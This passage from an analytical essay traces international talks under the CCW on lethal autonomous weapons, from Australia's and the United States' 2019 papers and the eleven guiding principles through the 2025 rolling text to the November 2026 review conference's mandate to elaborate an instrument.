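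Spreading control over many stages also spreads responsibility. Australia told the group that its system would ensure accountability, but Sanders warns that everyone in the sequence may assume that legal compliance is someone else's job. Devitt and Copeland describe the opposite danger, in which the operator takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere in the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Clear duties at each stage would reduce both risks. In its *Letter to the UK government*, Article 36 raised a related concern that Britain's similar approach might place too much of the control in early research and development.

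### The American version of the argument

The United States' paper for the March 2019 session, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, agrees with Australia that existing law is enough and recommends much the same measures: rigorous testing, training and doctrine, and legal review. It also points out that different people in a chain of command carry out different legal duties, which supports Australia's claim that control does not have to rest on a single decision.

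Australia organised its argument around the stages of a weapon's life, while the United States organised its argument around how a commander would use the weapon and what the law would then require. In the US view, an operator may lawfully rely on a machine's advice that an object is a military target only if doing so is consistent with due regard for civilians. That depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information the operator has, and how urgent the decision is. In combat, an operator might reasonably act on advice from an accurate machine if intelligence reports support it. If the machine often errs, other evidence contradicts its advice, and the decision is not urgent, the operator should look for more information before attacking.

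The United States used anti-tank mines as a comparison for weapons that find targets unknown to the operator. Soldiers who lay mines do not know which tank will set them off, but they can still obey the law. They must intend to attack only military objectives, judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and take precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. The comparison is legally useful but not very reassuring, and these precautions matter because mines stay dangerous after circumstances change.

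The US paper gives commanders more guidance than a list of stages does, because it identifies the facts that should affect their decisions, but it sets no acceptable error rate either. It also gives a good reason to link the stages as Australia proposed: a weapon designed and tested for one use may cause unforeseen problems if commanders use it for another.

### The August session

Gjorgjinski circulated draft conclusions in May and June, and in June he proposed discussing some of the points as possible new guiding principles. The delegations spent most of the August session on the draft report, according to PAX's *Convergence?* (2019). They finished at 03:08 on 22 August.

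The hardest argument was over human control. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) names France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the most vocal opponents of the term, including in the new principle. They accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore "human control" to the text. Acheson writes as a campaigner, but the chair's summary confirms that many delegations thought meaningful human control necessary while others questioned the value of the term.

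France's opposition is surprising because in 2017 it had proposed, with Germany, a declaration affirming human control. Earlier in 2019, its armed forces minister had also said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". Germany expected human control to be central to the talks in 2020.

Acheson also describes unequal treatment of delegations. When Russia asked for changes throughout the draft, the text went up on a screen so that everyone could follow them. Ireland and South Africa received no real answer when they asked why a passage on gender and racial bias in data had disappeared, even though nobody had objected to it. The passage remains in the chair's summary, which gives Gjorgjinski's own view of the talks and did not need consensus.

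The group recommended two more years of work. It could not agree whether that work should include the "development" of a framework for autonomous weapons or only its consideration and clarification, and left the choice to the CCW's parties.

### What principle (c) requires

The new principle was the only addition to the 2018 list, as Article 36 (2019) noted. The group inserted it as (c), so each later principle moved down one letter. Accountability and the chain of command, for example, moved from (c) to (d), and the suitability of the CCW from (j) to (k). The full list appears in the record of the November meeting at which the parties adopted it (United Nations, 2019).

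The first of principle (c)'s two sentences begins with "human-machine interaction", a broader term than control. A programmer who writes a weapon's software interacts with it, and so does an operator who can watch it on a screen but not stop it. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur at "various stages of the life cycle" of the weapon. The word "may" leaves the choice of stages open, so the principle does not require anyone to supervise an attack.

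Under the principle, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of the weapon complies with international law, particularly humanitarian law. States already had to comply with that law, but the principle adds the expectation that human involvement will be a means of doing so. This gives critics some basis for objecting to a weapon whose design gives people too little influence over it.

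Under the principle's second sentence, states determining the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole weapon system. This allows stricter limits in a city than at sea but sets no minimum for either. The objection to Australia's list of procedures therefore also applies to the principle.

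Principle (c) is the only one that Australia's 2019 paper could have influenced, because the other ten already existed in 2018. The timing and the shared idea that human involvement can occur at any stage of a weapon's life are consistent with that influence, but the idea was not new. The 2018 version of principle (b) already covered a weapon's entire life cycle. A list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a British paper of August 2018 on "human machine touchpoints" in weapon development and targeting. France and the United States each submitted papers that month on human-machine interaction in "development, deployment and use", a phrase that also appeared in the group's agenda.

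The wording does not suggest Australian influence either. Principle (c) does not mention a system of control, training or after-action evaluation, and it does not follow Australia's nine stages. Sanders assesses the Australian paper at length but does not connect it to the principle. Australia's detailed account may have made a life-cycle approach more persuasive to other delegations, but the British, French and American papers are at least as likely to have shaped the text. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin link the new principle to the group's growing interest in human control, although the final wording omits that term, from which Australia's system took its name.

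## The adoption of the principles and their use up to 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019 and adopted the eleven guiding principles, which form Annex III of the meeting's report. They also decided that the expert group's work for the next two years would cover the "development" of a framework for autonomous weapons as well as its clarification and consideration, a question the group had left open in August. The group could base its recommendations on the principles.

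### Legal status and omissions

A state that departs from the principles does not break the law for that reason alone, because they are not a protocol. They keep the 2018 caveat that they are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Some restate rules that already bind states. Principle (e), for example, concerns the review of new weapons, which Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. The principle does not create that duty for other states, such as the United States.

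The list does not define an autonomous weapon, so two governments can endorse all eleven principles while disagreeing about whether they apply to a particular missile. It does not ban any weapon that existing law allows or set a minimum level of human control. A state could accept the whole list and deploy a weapon that nobody supervises, if its own lawyers considered the weapon lawful.

### The ministers' declaration

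France and Germany had gathered political support for the principles before the CCW parties adopted them. On 26 September 2019, during the UN General Assembly in New York, foreign ministers endorsed the principles in a declaration under the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative. France and Germany presented this as the political declaration they had sought since 2017. It had the form they wanted, but the principles do not require human control, which was central to their original plan, and do not provide for a code of conduct or a committee of technical experts.

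Human Rights Watch objected at the time that the declaration fell far short of a treaty banning the weapons. It also called the goal of a "normative framework" ambiguous, because some governments took it to mean guidelines and others new law. Article 36 argued in its 2019 commentary that the principles were not an adequate response on their own. Both criticisms are fair, since neither the principles nor the declaration committed any government to negotiate.

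The declaration still had some value. Russia and the United States had opposed a political declaration in 2017, but neither blocked the principles in the CCW two years later. Later negotiators also reused the principles' agreed wording on responsibility. A treaty proposal in 2019 would almost certainly have failed for lack of consensus, so if states had not accepted a weak text, they would probably have adopted nothing.

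### From principles to a draft instrument

In 2021 France and Germany submitted an outline for a framework on autonomous weapons, which revived their idea of a committee of technical experts. The group's later drafts have not included the committee. But in September 2026 the United States suggested subgroups on particular legal or technical issues, and Norway suggested expert meetings alongside the negotiations, as states had held for explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. These experts would help write an instrument, whereas the committee proposed in 2017 was meant to monitor the technology.

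In 2023 the group received a more ambitious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). Governments would write the contents first and decide later whether they were binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits the description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The description would apparently include the anti-tank munitions that states discussed in 2018, although the draft allows some types to be excluded later. In 2017,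 France and Germany had wanted a definition to cover only future systems.

The table compares the eleven principles with this draft.

| | Guiding principle, in short | Counterpart in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Humanitarian law applies fully | The same rule, for development and use |
| (b) | Responsibility cannot pass to machines | The same rule, across the whole life cycle |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" |
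| (d) | Accountability through a human chain of command | The same rule, plus duties to investigate and report incidents |
| (e) | Legal review of new weapons | The same measure, extended to significant modifications |
| (f) | Security against hacking, proliferation and terrorism | None |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation | Specific measures on testing, training and bias |
| (h) | Considering how the technology could help uphold the law | None |
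| (i) | No anthropomorphism | A statement that the law imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines" |
| (j) | No obstacle to peaceful uses | None |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework | A reference to the CCW's scope, in square brackets |

India later said that the elements built on the principles and made them more concrete. That is true of the principles on law and responsibility. Principle (c) changed the most, because the draft names control, which states could not agree to do in 2019, and lists ways to achieve it. Under the draft, commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The term "context-appropriate" is still flexible, but these measures give a weapons reviewer more to check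 than the principle did.

### Humanitarian benefits and the life cycle

The draft does not claim that autonomous weapons can benefit civilians, and it has no counterpart to principle (h), the principle closest to the US paper of 2018. It does include one of the paper's examples, mechanisms by which a weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Under the draft, States should ensure that a weapon has such a mechanism or that people can deactivate it in time. The United States had cited these mechanisms as a reason to encourage the technology, whereas the draft treats them as a precaution against its dangers. Their inclusion is also weak evidence of American influence, because the idea is much older than the 2018 paper.

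Governments still argue in debate that autonomous weapons have benefits. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that these weapons already offer big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India warned against stigmatising new technologies, as the United States had in 2018. The US delegation made no claim about benefits at the 2026 meeting and spoke mainly about how to apply existing law.

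The December draft reflects Australia's view of control more closely. Its fourth part, which applies "throughout the entire life cycle" of a weapon, calls for human judgement and control and covers legal reviews, realistic testing, and training for commanders and operators. The limits on targets, time and area resemble the sixth of Australia's nine stages, weapon use parameters. The duty to investigate possible violations is a narrower version of the ninth stage, after-action evaluation.

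The draft nevertheless departs from Australia's 2019 conclusion that such measures made a ban unnecessary. It prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, even if the weapon has passed every earlier check. The resemblance does not prove that Australia supplied the wording, since other governments had promoted a life-cycle approach since 2018.

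### What the group removed in September 2026

In den Bosch circulated another draft on 5 June 2026, and the group held its last session in the week ending 4 September. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that it was uncertain whether states would agree on rules. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, after delegations gave up several parts of the draft.

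According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the March session, Pakistan's delegate recalled a late night in 2023 when delegations deleted almost everything of substance from the report. Pakistan wanted to protect the new elements by placing them in an annex, as the parties had done with the guiding principles. The group put them in the report's conclusions instead.

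At the preparatory meeting the following week, several delegations described what the report had lost. Brazil regretted the absence of the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway regretted that the report did not require human authorisation for significant changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Ireland cited the omission of legal reviews after modification and of the role of ethical perspectives. The December draft had covered all four points. Ireland and Brazil also regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil said every earlier version had included these. The December draft does not use the words, however, so the June draft had gone further than the December draft on this point.

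Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for making fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States and France both described some of the missing subjects as work for the next mandate. That is a plausible reason to postpone the technically difficult question of which software changes require a new legal review. It is a less convincing reason to postpone a rule that people must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, since Brazil regards this as part of existing humanitarian law.

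The report kept a characterisation of autonomous weapons, measures for different stages of their life cycle, and the rule that responsibility remains with people. It also affirmed the need for "control and human judgment", which combined "control", the term France and Germany had wanted in 2017, with "human judgment", the term the United States preferred. The US delegation, which had resisted a focus on control in 2018, praised this passage. According to Italy, people can exercise this control directly or indirectly, which is compatible with the view that decisions made long before an attack can be enough. Cuba complained that the report did not require meaningful control throughout the life cycle.

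The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly recalled general rules without explaining how to apply them. It still considered the report, together with the group's earlier work, a sufficient basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, again "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

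### National positions before the review conference

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, and a year later more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

France and Germany were among 50 states that asked in October 2026 for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. France and Germany had been more cautious in September. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate states could agree on. Germany wanted to advance work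 on a "meaningful instrument" and did not ask for negotiations. The two states had also submitted a paper on the options with Belgium and Singapore. Brazil rejected one of these options, which was simply to continue the existing talks.

France and Germany took a middle position again at the conference in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, summarises Politico's reporting that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Germany's position was a retreat from the draft protocol it had supported in October, but it was still more than either government had asked for in 2017.

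The United States told the preparatory meeting in September that the group needed several more years, more meeting days, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. It explained what further work an instrument would require and did not reject one outright. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report that Stanciuc cites. These accounts suggest that the United States would accept a long process and a written outcome but did not want to commit to binding rules.

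Australia's position in 2026 is less clear. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other governments in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law, which was consistent with its 2019 paper. It did not speak in the September 2026 debate on the group's report. Stanciuc's summary lists the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Israel and Russia as resisting binding rules in November. Australia is not on that list, but this does not show that it supported a treaty.

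### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegations continued the talks informally. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). About 100 of the 128 parties wanted legally binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, via The Jerusalem Post).

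*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies agree with him on the outcome. He writes that a clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

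On Friday afternoon delegations discussed a "framework protocol". The CCW is already a framework convention, and few seemed to know what a framework protocol to it would be. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the guarantee that the instrument would be a protocol. One version of the text described an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and the next version dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text no longer contained either phrase.

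The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open whether it would be legally binding. A group of experts is to report in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing. One diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility".

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his title, but attributes the final objections only to Russia. Reuters likewise lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules but says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Løvold also concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is only partly true of the United States, which had proposed five years of work on optional guidelines and accepted two years on an instrument that could still become binding.

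The 2021 review conference had already used the word "elaborate" when it told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate asked for elements of an instrument, and the group must now produce the instrument itself, which is an advance. The word "negotiate" would have signalled more political commitment, but the result would still have needed consensus, so Russia could have refused a finished treaty just as it refused the mandate.

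Løvold argues that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. South Africa wanted negotiations but had argued against this in September because separate processes could deepen divisions between states. Singapore added that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most capable of building autonomous weapons did not join it. A treaty made elsewhere could still bind its members and give them an agreed standard for judging others, but it would not bind Russia or the United States without their consent.
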